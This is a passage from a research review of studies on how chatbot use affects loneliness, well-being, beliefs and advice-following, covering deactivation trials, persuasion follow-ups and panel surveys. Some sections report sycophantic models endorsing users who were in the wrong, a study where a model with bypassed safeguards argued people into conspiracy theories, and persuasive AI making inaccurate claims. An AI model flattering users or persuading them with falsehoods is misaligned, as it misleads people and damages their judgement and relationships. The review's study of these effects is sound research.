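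The team also changed its main analysis. It had preregistered a comparison of scores at the start and end of the trial, but the published model uses every survey in between. The researchers disclose the change and say an analysis closer to the plan gave estimates of similar size and direction. That is reassuring about the size of the effect, but it doesn't show whether the result would still be significant, which matters when the p-value is 0.03.

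Participants also knew they were going without AI, and the daily surveys kept asking how many people they had seen, so after two weeks they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. To limit such demand effects, the team had the control group give up AI for one day, but this only partly works because people expect less from one day off than from fourteen. Allcott and colleagues used the same safeguard in the larger Facebook trial and still say they can't rule out demand effects.

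The results count slightly against the explanation that participants exaggerated how sociable they had been to please the researchers. Participants who wanted to please them would probably have said they felt happier too, but those in the two-week arm reported no significant improvement in mood. However, questions about company might have led them to exaggerate only how sociable they had been. Counting the calls and messages to friends on participants' phones would help settle this, because the count wouldn't depend on self-reports.

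A research grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants. The researchers say they decided to study ChatGPT before receiving the money and that the company had no part in the work. In any case, OpenAI would not have hoped for this result.

### A larger effect after people went back

The estimated benefit of the break rose from 0.10 to 0.16 after people started using AI again. If AI use makes people lonelier, the benefit should have faded.

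The two numbers aren't directly comparable. The first averages four surveys taken during the break, while the second comes from a separate model of a single survey two weeks later, which 442 people answered. If the difference between the arms had grown steadily over the four surveys, from 0.04 to 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, the average would be 0.10. A follow-up figure of 0.16 would then mean the effect hadn't changed since the last day of the break.

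The increase could also be due to chance, because the follow-up estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the rise of 0.06. The main question is therefore why the effect lasted.

A plausible explanation from Zhao and colleagues is that people didn't fully return to their earlier AI use. Participants in the two-week arm used AI less in the two weeks after the break than in the two weeks before it, much as people in the first Facebook trial stayed away from Facebook. But the usage records cover only the 172 people in that arm who agreed to share them, and they may have been the ones most pleased with the change. Some participants may also have kept up a new habit, such as asking a colleague first, even on days when they used ChatGPT.

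The researchers also suggest that effects on autonomy and competence (the sense of being good at things) take longer than two weeks to develop, since both improved significantly only at the follow-up. Participants in the South Korean diary study felt prouder of work they had done without a language model, but they were slow and frustrated while they did it. If the same happened in the American trial, the frustration could have hidden the benefit until people had their assistants back. This explanation is a guess, and because the trial measured several needs at two points, a couple of late improvements could also be chance.

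### Stopping is not starting in reverse

iProfesional concludes that the trial doesn't prove that AI causes loneliness in daily life. As a warning against headlines, that is fair. But if the result holds up, these users were lonelier with their assistants than they would have been without them for two weeks, and that is a causal claim about their daily lives. The trial can't show that starting to use ChatGPT made them lonely in the first place, and some of the benefit may come from the novelty of a break.

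The team replies that established use is more important to study, and that experiments on newcomers will become harder to run as fewer people remain who have never used AI. They also found that loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, as they would expect if assistants gradually replace other sources of help. But people chose when to start, and those who started in 2023 may differ from later adopters in other ways, such as working alone at a computer all day.

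Trials that had people start talking to a chatbot aren't directly comparable, because they involved a different kind of conversation. Fortune (2026) reported that people in the French trial ate more meals alone and saw less of their friends and family after a month of personal chats, which is consistent with the American result. But the French trial didn't test the effects of starting to ask a chatbot for practical help, such as recipes.

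The American trial also took AI away from individuals rather than whole groups. Participants' colleagues still had ChatGPT, and some may have used it to answer participants' questions. Allcott and colleagues note that the effects could differ if many people left a platform at once, and this seems even more likely for requests for help, which involve two people. If a whole office stopped using AI, each person would both ask for help and be asked more often. That might bring colleagues closer or wear out the few with the most expertise. The trial surveyed only the people who gave up AI, so nobody knows whether the relatives and colleagues they turned to also felt less lonely.

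## Trials of advice and belief change with later follow-up

Chatbots can also change what people believe and what they decide to do. Researchers have tested this on thousands of people, but nearly always with one conversation rather than weeks of use. A single chat made people who believed a conspiracy theory less sure of it for at least two months, and a small part of a shift in political views lasted for most of a year. No trial appears to have assigned people to weeks of conversation and then measured their beliefs about politics, health or anything else in the outside world.

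### One conversation, many conversations or no follow-up

Three designs are easy to confuse here, because all of them start with someone talking to a chatbot.

In a follow-up trial, people have one conversation, then answer the same questions right afterward and again weeks or months later, so researchers can see how long a change lasts. At least six projects have used this design to study persuasion or advice.

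At least three repeated-exposure trials, in which people have many conversations over several weeks, measured something close to belief or advice, but they asked about AI itself. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether AI is conscious, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked whom they would go to with a personal problem. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked whether they would choose an AI or a human for support in various situations. Like the MIT Media Lab trial, it lasted 28 days and had nine arms and a five-minute minimum. It reports that support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it.

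At least four of the experiments below are single-session experiments, in which people answer questions before and after one conversation and the researchers never contact them again. These experiments can show that a conversation changed someone's mind, but not whether the change lasted.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported the best-known follow-up result in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who rated their belief at least 50.

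The researchers then randomly assigned people to discuss either their theory or an unrelated topic with the model. For the first group, they instructed the model to argue against the theory and respond to the person's own evidence. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in people who discussed their theory than in the control group. The difference was 12.3 points in the second experiment, which had no follow-up. About 27% of those who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended up below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. So most people still leaned toward their theory, but with less confidence.

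Costello and colleagues recontacted participants in the first experiment after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. The estimated change at two months was 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.24 to 2.31. A rebound of about two points, roughly a seventh of the original effect, would also fit the data. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief, the estimated effect was still 12.7 points.

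These figures predate a correction. The journal *Science* issued a notice, which Phelan summarized in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The screening criteria in the paper differed from those in its analysis code, and a coding error had added spliced rows to the public dataset. The researchers said that a corrected analysis gave results of similar size and the same statistical significance. In September 2026 they posted the corrected data as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the abstract still reports a reduction in belief of about 20% that remained after two months. The point estimates may have moved a little, but the errors don't seem to have produced the finding.

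Other experiments also support the finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). These experiments are especially useful because his group is independent of the original team. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to antisemitic theories with 1,224 people in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, but their team includes all three original researchers.

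Two further experiments tested why the conversations work. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation in 1,297 people and found that most of the changes did not eliminate the effect. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human, so they aren't simply deferring to a machine. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot that asked people to reflect on their uncertainties also left them less convinced, so a chatbot may not have to argue.

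The effect was smaller for theories about recent events. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, researchers recruited 1,514 people who held conspiratorial beliefs about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation with the debunking chatbot reduced belief by about seven points compared with a chat about cats and dogs. A fact sheet had a fifth to a seventh of that effect. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, an earlier paper, covers only the Trump experiment, which had 789 participants.

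Two months later, someone tried to assassinate Trump again, and that team ran a follow-up. People who had talked to the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this second attempt would be hidden from the public. If 40% of the others believed this, for example, half the odds would mean 25% of the chatbot group did. This is a tougher test than repeating the original question, because people had to apply whatever they had learned to a new event. A similar follow-up after Kirk's death was less conclusive, so the Trump result needs replication.

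Chatbots can also lead people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model with its safeguards bypassed argued for theories that participants were undecided about. Immediately after measuring the effect, the researchers told participants that the model had deceived them and had it correct its false claims in a second conversation. This was the decent thing to do, but it means nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Because researchers have to undo a harmful change the same day but can follow a helpful one for two months, most of the evidence on how long such changes last comes from conversations meant to correct people.

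### Political views faded faster

In trials of political persuasion, researchers can usually wait until after a follow-up to show people the other side. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early test in which OpenAI did this with more than 3,800 Americans. A week after participants had spoken with the model, its effect on their party preferences was only 0.8%. They then heard recordings that supported the opposing view.

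*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, with 76,977 UK adults in total. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The researchers contacted people from the first of these experiments again a month later. For conversations with GPT-4o, 36% of the effect of a participant's first conversation remained, and 42% of the effect of the second. They also report that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive than a written message. This implies an initial effect of about 10 points, of which about four would have remained after a month.

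Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, waited much longer. In three experiments, people discussed UK policies with an AI or with a human persuader. The humans ranged from ordinary survey participants to world debating champions and professional canvassers. The control group had a non-political chat with ChatGPT. In September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 participants rated the same policies again:

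| Trial | First effect | Time until follow-up | Later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | 16.8 points | Two months | No significant change | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | About 10 points | One month | About 4 points | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | 12.9 points | Five to ten months | 1.9 points | 14% |
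| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, humans | 7.3 points | Five to ten months | 0.4 points (not significant) | 5% |

The 1.9-point effect for AI is small (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), though it is a little surprising that conversations with a median length of 14 minutes still had any effect after so long. About a third of participants didn't return, but return rates were similar for AI and human conversations, and the AI's effect was still larger than the humans' in checks for drop-out.

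Changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted much better than changes in policy views. One possible reason is that people keep hearing arguments about taxes or immigration from newspapers, parties and relatives, which pull them back toward their old positions, while someone who has dropped a theory about the moon landing may hear nothing about it for months. Another is that the conspiracy conversations dealt with each person's own reasons for believing. Both explanations are guesses, because no trial has compared the two kinds of belief using the same chatbot and the same delay before follow-up.

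Beliefs that persist after several months may also be false. In the 2026 experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

Hackenburg's team also ran a fourth experiment, in which participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity had already received the money from the first one. Short-lived persuasion can still matter a good deal if someone donates, votes or resigns before it fades.

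### Two paths through the same two measurements

The share of an effect that remains after one month is weak evidence of how much will remain after two. If a conversation moves people by 10 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month, the remaining effect is 4 points, which is close to the GPT-4o result.

On one path, the effect keeps shrinking at the same rate:

effect after t months = 10 × 0.4ᵗ

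On the other, 6 of the 10 points are a passing reaction that disappears within the month, and the other 4 are a lasting change. Perhaps people forget most of the arguments but remember one that convinced them. Both paths go through 10 points at the start and 4 points after a month:

| Months after the conversation | Shrinks at a constant rate | Settles at a lasting level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
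| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 4 |

At least one more measurement is needed to distinguish constant shrinkage from a lasting level. The 2026 follow-up provides a rough one, although it used other models and issues. Constant shrinkage would leave 1% of the effect after five months and practically nothing after ten, while a lasting level would leave 40%. The follow-up found 14%, and the confidence interval for the remaining effect corresponds to about 3% to 26%, so neither pattern fits well. Political persuasion may fade quickly at first and then more slowly, but a single later measurement can't show whether it eventually stops fading.

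The conspiracy trial has three measurements after the conversation, and the effect did not visibly decline between them. This is better evidence of a lasting change, at least up to two months.

### Following a chatbot's advice

Advice is easier to follow up than belief in one respect, because researchers can ask people what they did. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Participants answered questions about their choice of health, career or relationships, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed the subject they had chosen and received advice, while the control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to report on their well-being and whether they had followed any advice.

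In the advice groups, 75.6% of participants said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had only chatted about their hobbies. The advice conversations therefore added about 16 percentage points. This difference is hard to interpret because following a suggestion to try a new bread recipe differs from following one to ask for a raise. Some participants probably also counted things they would have done anyway.

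Even among people who described very serious problems, 62% reported acting on the advice, and people reported following high-stakes advice at similar rates. The rate was lowest for serious problems, so people may have been somewhat more careful with them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalized models, cites another sign of caution: people adopted a chatbot's moral advice less often when it justified the advice badly.

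Luettgau and colleagues also randomly varied how the chatbot gave advice. Giving it the participant's personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructing it to be more cautious or more practical made no reliable difference. The software screened every reply for harm and regenerated the ones it flagged. The researchers estimate that 22 participants would otherwise have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The results therefore apply to GPT-4o with this screening.

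The advice did not measurably improve well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had received advice felt worse than the control group, possibly because they had just spent 20 minutes on a problem while the others talked about something they enjoyed. Two to three weeks later, the groups no longer differed. People who got personalized advice reported higher well-being than those who got general advice, a finding worth testing again.

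The control group was much smaller than the advice groups combined. If all nine conditions were the same size, it had about 256 people, and the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.19 standard deviations before any adjustment for starting scores. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It also had no group without a chatbot, so the advice and control conversations may have helped equally or not at all. A single piece of advice would have to be very good to make someone measurably happier three weeks later. People who consult a chatbot every day might gain more or follow more bad advice.

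### When the chatbot takes the user's side

Advice can also affect how people judge their own behavior. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a dispute. When the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

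The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, people read about a dispute and imagined being the person at fault. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side readily or did not. *Science* published a version of this work in 2026 with 2,405 participants, but the figures here are from the earlier paper.

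| Difference on a seven-point scale, agreeable minus less agreeable chatbot | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction of having been right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Repairing the relationship included apologizing, putting things right or changing one's behavior. People in both experiments also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more willing to use it again for similar problems.

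The effects were much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. They knew details that the chatbot didn't, and had probably already made up their minds about much of the conflict. In the imagined disputes, the comparison chatbot told people they were wrong, so some of the difference between the groups may have come from people accepting its criticism. A third group that got no chatbot response would have shown how much each chatbot changed people's views.

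Participants answered the questions right after using the chatbot. They may have felt less sure of themselves the next day, especially if they met the other person. People who are willing to apologize may not do it, and people who intend to use a chatbot again often forget. To find out what participants did, the researchers would have had to ask a few weeks later whether the two people were on speaking terms and whether the participant had used the chatbot again.

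The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues partly fills this gap. Feeling understood by the agreeable chatbot statistically accounted for 59% of the shift toward taking personal problems to AI, and finding the conversations helpful accounted for 48%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Increased certainty did not account for the shift. An agreeable chatbot may therefore make people more certain in the moment, as Cheng's team found, but lead them to take personal problems to AI by making them feel understood.

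### Whether effects add up

Daily use can increase a lasting change from one conversation only if later conversations add something new. Once a chatbot has persuaded a man that the moon landing happened, further conversations might keep his belief from slipping back, but they wouldn't move it much further. The conspiracy result is compatible with this, but also with a second conversation having a large effect, since most participants still leaned toward their theory after the first.

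Effects that fade can still accumulate. Suppose that a person has one persuasive conversation a month about the same subject, that each adds 10 points and leaves 4 a month later, and that the effects simply add up. If each effect shrinks at a constant rate, her total change straight after each conversation will be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and it will level off just below 17. If each conversation instead leaves a lasting 4 points, the total will be 10, then 14, 18 and 22, and it will keep rising until she reaches the end of the scale. The effect of a single conversation looks the same after a month in both cases, but the long-run effects are very different. With daily conversations, even effects that fade within a week could accumulate.

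Adding up the effects of separate conversations probably overestimates their total effect, because arguments get repetitive and people get bored. But later conversations could also be more persuasive than the first if people come to trust the chatbot. A single session might then show no effect while a month of use had a large one.

The repeated-exposure trials don't suggest a general rule for how effects change with repeated use. A chatbot's warmth affected beliefs about AI consciousness only after repeated conversations in Kirk's trials, while relief from loneliness didn't build up in De Freitas's. In Ibrahim's trial, the shift toward seeking advice from AI appeared early and lasted for the three weeks, so it looks more like a single change than a steady increase. None of these outcomes is a belief about the outside world, and such beliefs may change differently.

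Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people converse with it. Their participants had about four conversations each on average, but the analysis estimated how each conversation affected views on the issue discussed, not the combined effect of several. To test whether effects accumulate, researchers could randomly assign people to have one, five or twenty conversations about the same question and survey everyone again months later. This would be fairly easy with a chatbot that corrects false beliefs, but a trial of one that reinforces them would have to leave people misinformed for months, and an ethics committee would have good reason to reject it.

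## Studies that follow users for months without assigning them

A panel study avoids this ethical problem because researchers only survey people about chatbots they already use. Two such studies followed adults for about a year. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) found that lonelier people later used chatbots more for social purposes. On one of their two measures, people who used chatbots more this way also became lonelier. In *Living with AI Companions*, Yutong Zhang and colleagues linked stronger engagement with Character.AI to slightly lower well-being. Neither study can establish that chatbots caused the loneliness or lower well-being.

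The loneliness trials lasted six weeks at most, and most of their participants chatted because researchers had asked them to. People in a panel study chat as they please, but without random assignment, researchers have to adjust statistically for earlier differences between them.

### How a cross-lagged model works

The usual tool is the cross-lagged panel model. With two surveys, or waves, and two variables, it consists of two equations:

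loneliness₂ = α₁ + s₁ × loneliness₁ + c × use₁ + error

use₂ = α₂ + s₂ × use₁ + d × loneliness₁ + error

The numbers after "loneliness" and "use" are wave numbers. The terms with s account for each variable's stability, and c and d are the cross-lagged coefficients.

Suppose two people both score 20 on the ULS-8 in January, and only one of them uses a chatbot for company. If the chatbot user in such pairs is typically lonelier in May, scoring 20.5 to the other person's 20.0, c is 0.5.

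Among people who don't use a chatbot in January, suppose those who score 24 for loneliness are 4 percentage points more likely to be using one in May than those who score 16. Then d is 0.5 percentage points for each point of loneliness.

In a panel study, greater loneliness can predict more chatbot use later, and more chatbot use can also predict greater loneliness later. A trial that assigns chatbot use can only estimate the effect of use on loneliness, and researchers can't assign people to months of feeling lonely. Evidence on whether loneliness leads to chatbot use therefore has to come mainly from panel studies.

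### Comparing people with each other or with themselves

A shy man may always be fairly lonely and always use a chatbot, while a sociable woman is neither lonely nor interested in one. Comparing them would show a link between chatbot use and loneliness, even if his loneliness never changes with how much he chats. To learn whether chatting affects him, researchers would check whether he is lonelier than usual after months in which he chatted more than usual.

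An ordinary cross-lagged model mixes these two comparisons, as Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, acknowledges. To separate them, researchers split each score into two parts:

loneliness in a given wave = the person's own average + that wave's deviation from it

Some studies measure how far each person's chatbot use, and an outcome such as loneliness, deviate from that person's own average at each wave. They then test whether a deviation in one predicts a deviation in the other at the next wave. This removes the effect of stable traits such as shyness, which are part of the person's average. The method normally requires at least three waves.

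Events between surveys can still bias the results. Suppose a woman's closest friend moves abroad in February. She immediately starts chatting with a bot most evenings, but her loneliness deepens slowly as she realizes how few other friends she has. She reports heavier chatbot use than usual in May and more loneliness than usual in September. The chatbot seems to have made her lonelier, although her friend's move caused both changes.

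### Four surveys over twelve months

Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults up to four times, at four-month intervals. Half lived in the UK, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia, and their average age was 40, according to Hedrih. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 answered all four surveys and 466 answered three.

At each wave, participants reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included regular conversations and companionship as well as advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% reported any such use at each wave. Participants also answered one question about how emotionally isolated they had felt and completed a broader measure of social connection.

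| Measure | Did use predict it at the next wave? | Did it predict use at the next wave? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation | Yes, more use predicted more isolation | Yes, more isolation predicted more use |
| Social connection | No significant link | Yes, less connection predicted more use |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbot use predicts loneliness, because only the first result appeared with both measures of loneliness.

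Dunn, who also worked on the trial with Sam, offers an explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She thinks social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months with a chatbot would hardly change it, while feelings of isolation come and go more easily.

Measurement error could also account for some of the difference, because a single question is usually noisier than a broad scale. A woman who is usually lonely might take the first survey after a good weekend and give the same answer as a man who is rarely lonely. The model then treats them as equally lonely, but by the next survey her reported loneliness has gone back up. If lonely people use chatbots more, people like her will be more common among users, and chatbot use will appear to have made them lonelier.

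If true loneliness never changed, correlated at 0.2 with chatbot use, and was unaffected by it, an ordinary cross-lagged model would still show use predicting later loneliness. The coefficient would be about 0.06 standard deviations if 40% of the variation in answers were noise, and about 0.02 if only 10% were. Comparing people with their own averages would remove this error, because a person's average includes both their good weekends and their usual state.

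Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that people felt less socially connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more, and that other life events didn't predict more use either. This makes it less likely that such events explain the link between use and isolation. But a friendship that gradually fades could easily affect both use and isolation, and it would hardly count as a major life event.

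Links in both directions suggest a vicious circle, in which lonely people chat more and become lonelier still. The strength of this circle depends on the size of the links. If both were 0.05 standard deviations, for example, a person whose loneliness rose by one standard deviation would use a chatbot 0.05 standard deviations more at the next survey. That extra use would add only 0.0025 standard deviations (0.05 × 0.05) to her loneliness four months later. Average social use also didn't change significantly over the year, which is evidence against a rapid spiral in large numbers of people.

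Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and caution against strong conclusions. They write that "increased" use predicted "increased" loneliness. This wording could mean that they compared each person with herself over time, but an ordinary cross-lagged model also justifies it, because such a model controls for earlier loneliness.

### A year on Character.AI

Most of Folk and Dunn's participants didn't use chatbots socially at any given wave. For a study reported in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues recruited a more committed group, US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its chatbots. About half had used it for more than a year. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second, on average 362.5 days later, and 108 of those had stopped using Character.AI.

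The researchers measured engagement in three ways:

- Intensity combined daily time with attachment, such as how sorry people would be if the chatbots disappeared.
- Companionship use was how far people treated the chatbots as company.
- Self-disclosure was how comfortable they felt telling them personal things.

People who were more engaged than others at the start tended to remain so. A person one standard deviation higher in intensity at the first survey was 0.43 standard deviations higher a year later, with the other two measures held fixed. Intensity also predicted more companionship use (0.32) and self-disclosure (0.28). People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship later used them more intensively than others did.

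Zhang and colleagues interpret this as different kinds of engagement reinforcing one another. The coefficients show only that people who were more involved than others tended to remain so, not that involvement grew overall. Average agreement that people felt out of touch without their chatbots fell from 3.54 to 2.72 out of 7. Less intensive users were more likely to answer the second survey, which may explain part of the fall.

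The 331 people who kept using the chatbots were asked to describe the relationship in a few keywords. The number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 in the first survey to 217 in the second. Some of this increase may come from fuller answers, because the number whose descriptions covered several kinds of use also rose, from 153 to 180.

### From companionship to less company

The well-being score averaged six ratings, only one of which was about loneliness. Among people who started the year with the same well-being and intensity, those one standard deviation higher in intensity at the second survey had well-being 0.08 standard deviations lower. That difference would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th.

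The estimates for companionship and self-disclosure were similar (−0.06 and −0.07), but the evidence for them was weaker. The self-disclosure estimate narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056), and the companionship estimate was not significant when the researchers used people's own ratings of their purpose instead of keywords (p = 0.10).

Zhang and colleagues propose that chatbots lower well-being by displacing time with people. In their data, each standard deviation of intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time spent with others in person, and each standard deviation of in-person time went with 0.14 higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human contact:

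−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024

The other −0.06 remained after the researchers adjusted for in-person time. They write that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links, but it accounts for less than a third of this one. They may have described it this way because the remainder was no longer significant (p = 0.074). Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the remainder was −0.11 and significant.

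A more serious problem is that the team asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, with one question about the past week. Engagement, contact and well-being in this calculation all come from that survey, so their order is as unclear as in the Replika analysis.

Someone who became depressed in the spring might see friends less, chat more and report low well-being, and her answers would fit the proposed path. Adjusting for her well-being a year earlier wouldn't correct for this, because she wasn't depressed then. The researchers also didn't test whether people with lower well-being at the start became more engaged later, the direction for which Folk and Dunn's evidence is strongest.

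The first survey's engagement scores are more useful for establishing which came first, because they predate the final measure of well-being by a year. When Zhang and colleagues used them in place of the later scores, the link with well-being was still negative but weaker. It was about −0.06 standard deviations for intensity, calculated from the coefficients in their main model. This is closer to a true cross-lagged estimate, though it still compares people with one another. With only two waves, the researchers couldn't reliably separate changes within each person from stable differences between people.

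Two waves could have supported the displacement claim better if the team had asked about human contact in both. They could then have tested whether earlier chatbot use predicted a later fall in contact, and whether earlier contact predicted later well-being. Multiplying those two figures would estimate how much chatbot use affects well-being through contact, with each cause measured before its effect, provided that both links stay the same from one year to the next. With three waves, they could have followed the whole sequence, but events that affected chatbot use, contact and well-being could still have biased the results.

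### Shorter panels disagree about the effect of use

Hu surveyed 1,200 students at four vocational colleges in China three times during one semester. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely about eight weeks later. This held mainly for students who already had good support from family and friends. But students who felt more supported by chatbots also became more anxious in social situations, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness.

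These results concern how supported students felt, not how much they chatted. Hu tried to compare students with their own averages, but the software couldn't find a stable solution, so the published estimates mix changes within each student with differences between students. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The average depression score was almost the same in the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45), with a similar spread, but the share of students above the screening threshold rose from 55.0% to 72.9%.

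*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT more for questions or advice were lonelier, and this loneliness linked their use to lower well-being. The researchers did not find the same pattern in changes over the six months. They suggest that the effects may be short-lived, but another possible explanation is that lonely people have fewer others to ask.

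Evidence from younger people also suggests that distress comes before dependence on AI. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

### How the panels compare with the trials

| Study | What researchers compared | Time span | Result |
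|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | More and less social use | Four months between surveys | More isolation, no significant change in connection |
| Zhang and colleagues | People one standard deviation apart in intensity | About a year | Well-being 0.08 standard deviations lower with more intensity |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal chats and life as usual | 28 days | More loneliness with chats |
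| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks and one day without AI | Two weeks | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower after the longer break |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | 21 days | No significant difference |

The panels found effects in the same direction as the French trial and the American deactivation trial. They are consistent with the Replika trial, which was too small to detect effects of around 0.1 standard deviations. They are also consistent with De Freitas's finding that people feel less lonely right after a chat, since a feeling that fades by the next day would hardly show up in surveys months apart.

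The Character.AI and deactivation results are similar in size partly by coincidence. The Character.AI result is a difference in well-being between more and less engaged users of companion chatbots, while the deactivation result is a difference in loneliness after nearly two extra weeks without assistants that people had used mostly for work.

The panel estimates show no sign that a year of use has a much larger effect than two weeks without it, as it might if harm built up steadily. But they may miss part of any long-term harm. Half of the Character.AI users had already used it for more than a year when the study began. Adjusting for their first well-being score would remove any harm from that time from the estimates, much as adjusting for week-one dependence would in the MIT Media Lab trial. This could also explain why people who had used Character.AI for longer did no worse over the following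 year, even though the break in Zhao's trial helped people with older ChatGPT accounts more.

The deactivation trial is also better evidence for displacement than the Character.AI study, because Zhao's team assigned participants to the longer break and those participants then saw more people in person. But using a chatbot can lead to human contact. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used an AI to prepare for it and the others used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. A panel survey that counts both this kind of advice and late-night companionship as social use could average a helpful effect with a harmful one.

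## Heavy users and whether more use causes harm

In several studies, people who used chatbots more also reported being lonelier, more dependent or less happy. But no trial appears to have randomly assigned people to different amounts of daily chatbot use, so nobody knows whether the extra time caused these differences. Very few people in these studies used a chatbot for hours a day, and each research team defined heavy use differently.

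### Who counts as a heavy user

OpenAI can see how much everyone uses ChatGPT, so it can find far heavier users than a trial is likely to recruit. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion study to the MIT Media Lab trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for these users among people who used voice mode. Each day, they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and kept them in the heavy group for the rest of the study.

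The trial had nobody comparable to the users on OpenAI's list, since even its most active participant averaged under 28 minutes a day. To study heavy use, Phang and colleagues divided the 981 participants into ten equal groups by total time, so "heavy" meant about the top 98. OpenAI's list is based on message counts instead of minutes, so one cut-off can't be converted exactly into the other.

| Study | Who counts as a heavy user |
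|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues, ChatGPT users | Anyone who was among the day's 1,000 most active voice users at least once |
| Phang and colleagues, trial participants | The top tenth by estimated total time |
| Fang and colleagues | No cut-off; the regression compares people one standard deviation apart in daily time |
| Zhao and colleagues | No heavy group, but everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day |

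Using ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day was barely enough to qualify for the deactivation trial, but it was almost three times the average daily use in the MIT trial.

Time spent is also a poor measure of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, reports that time-based measures didn't match well with how dependent participants said they were.

### A few people account for most of the emotional use

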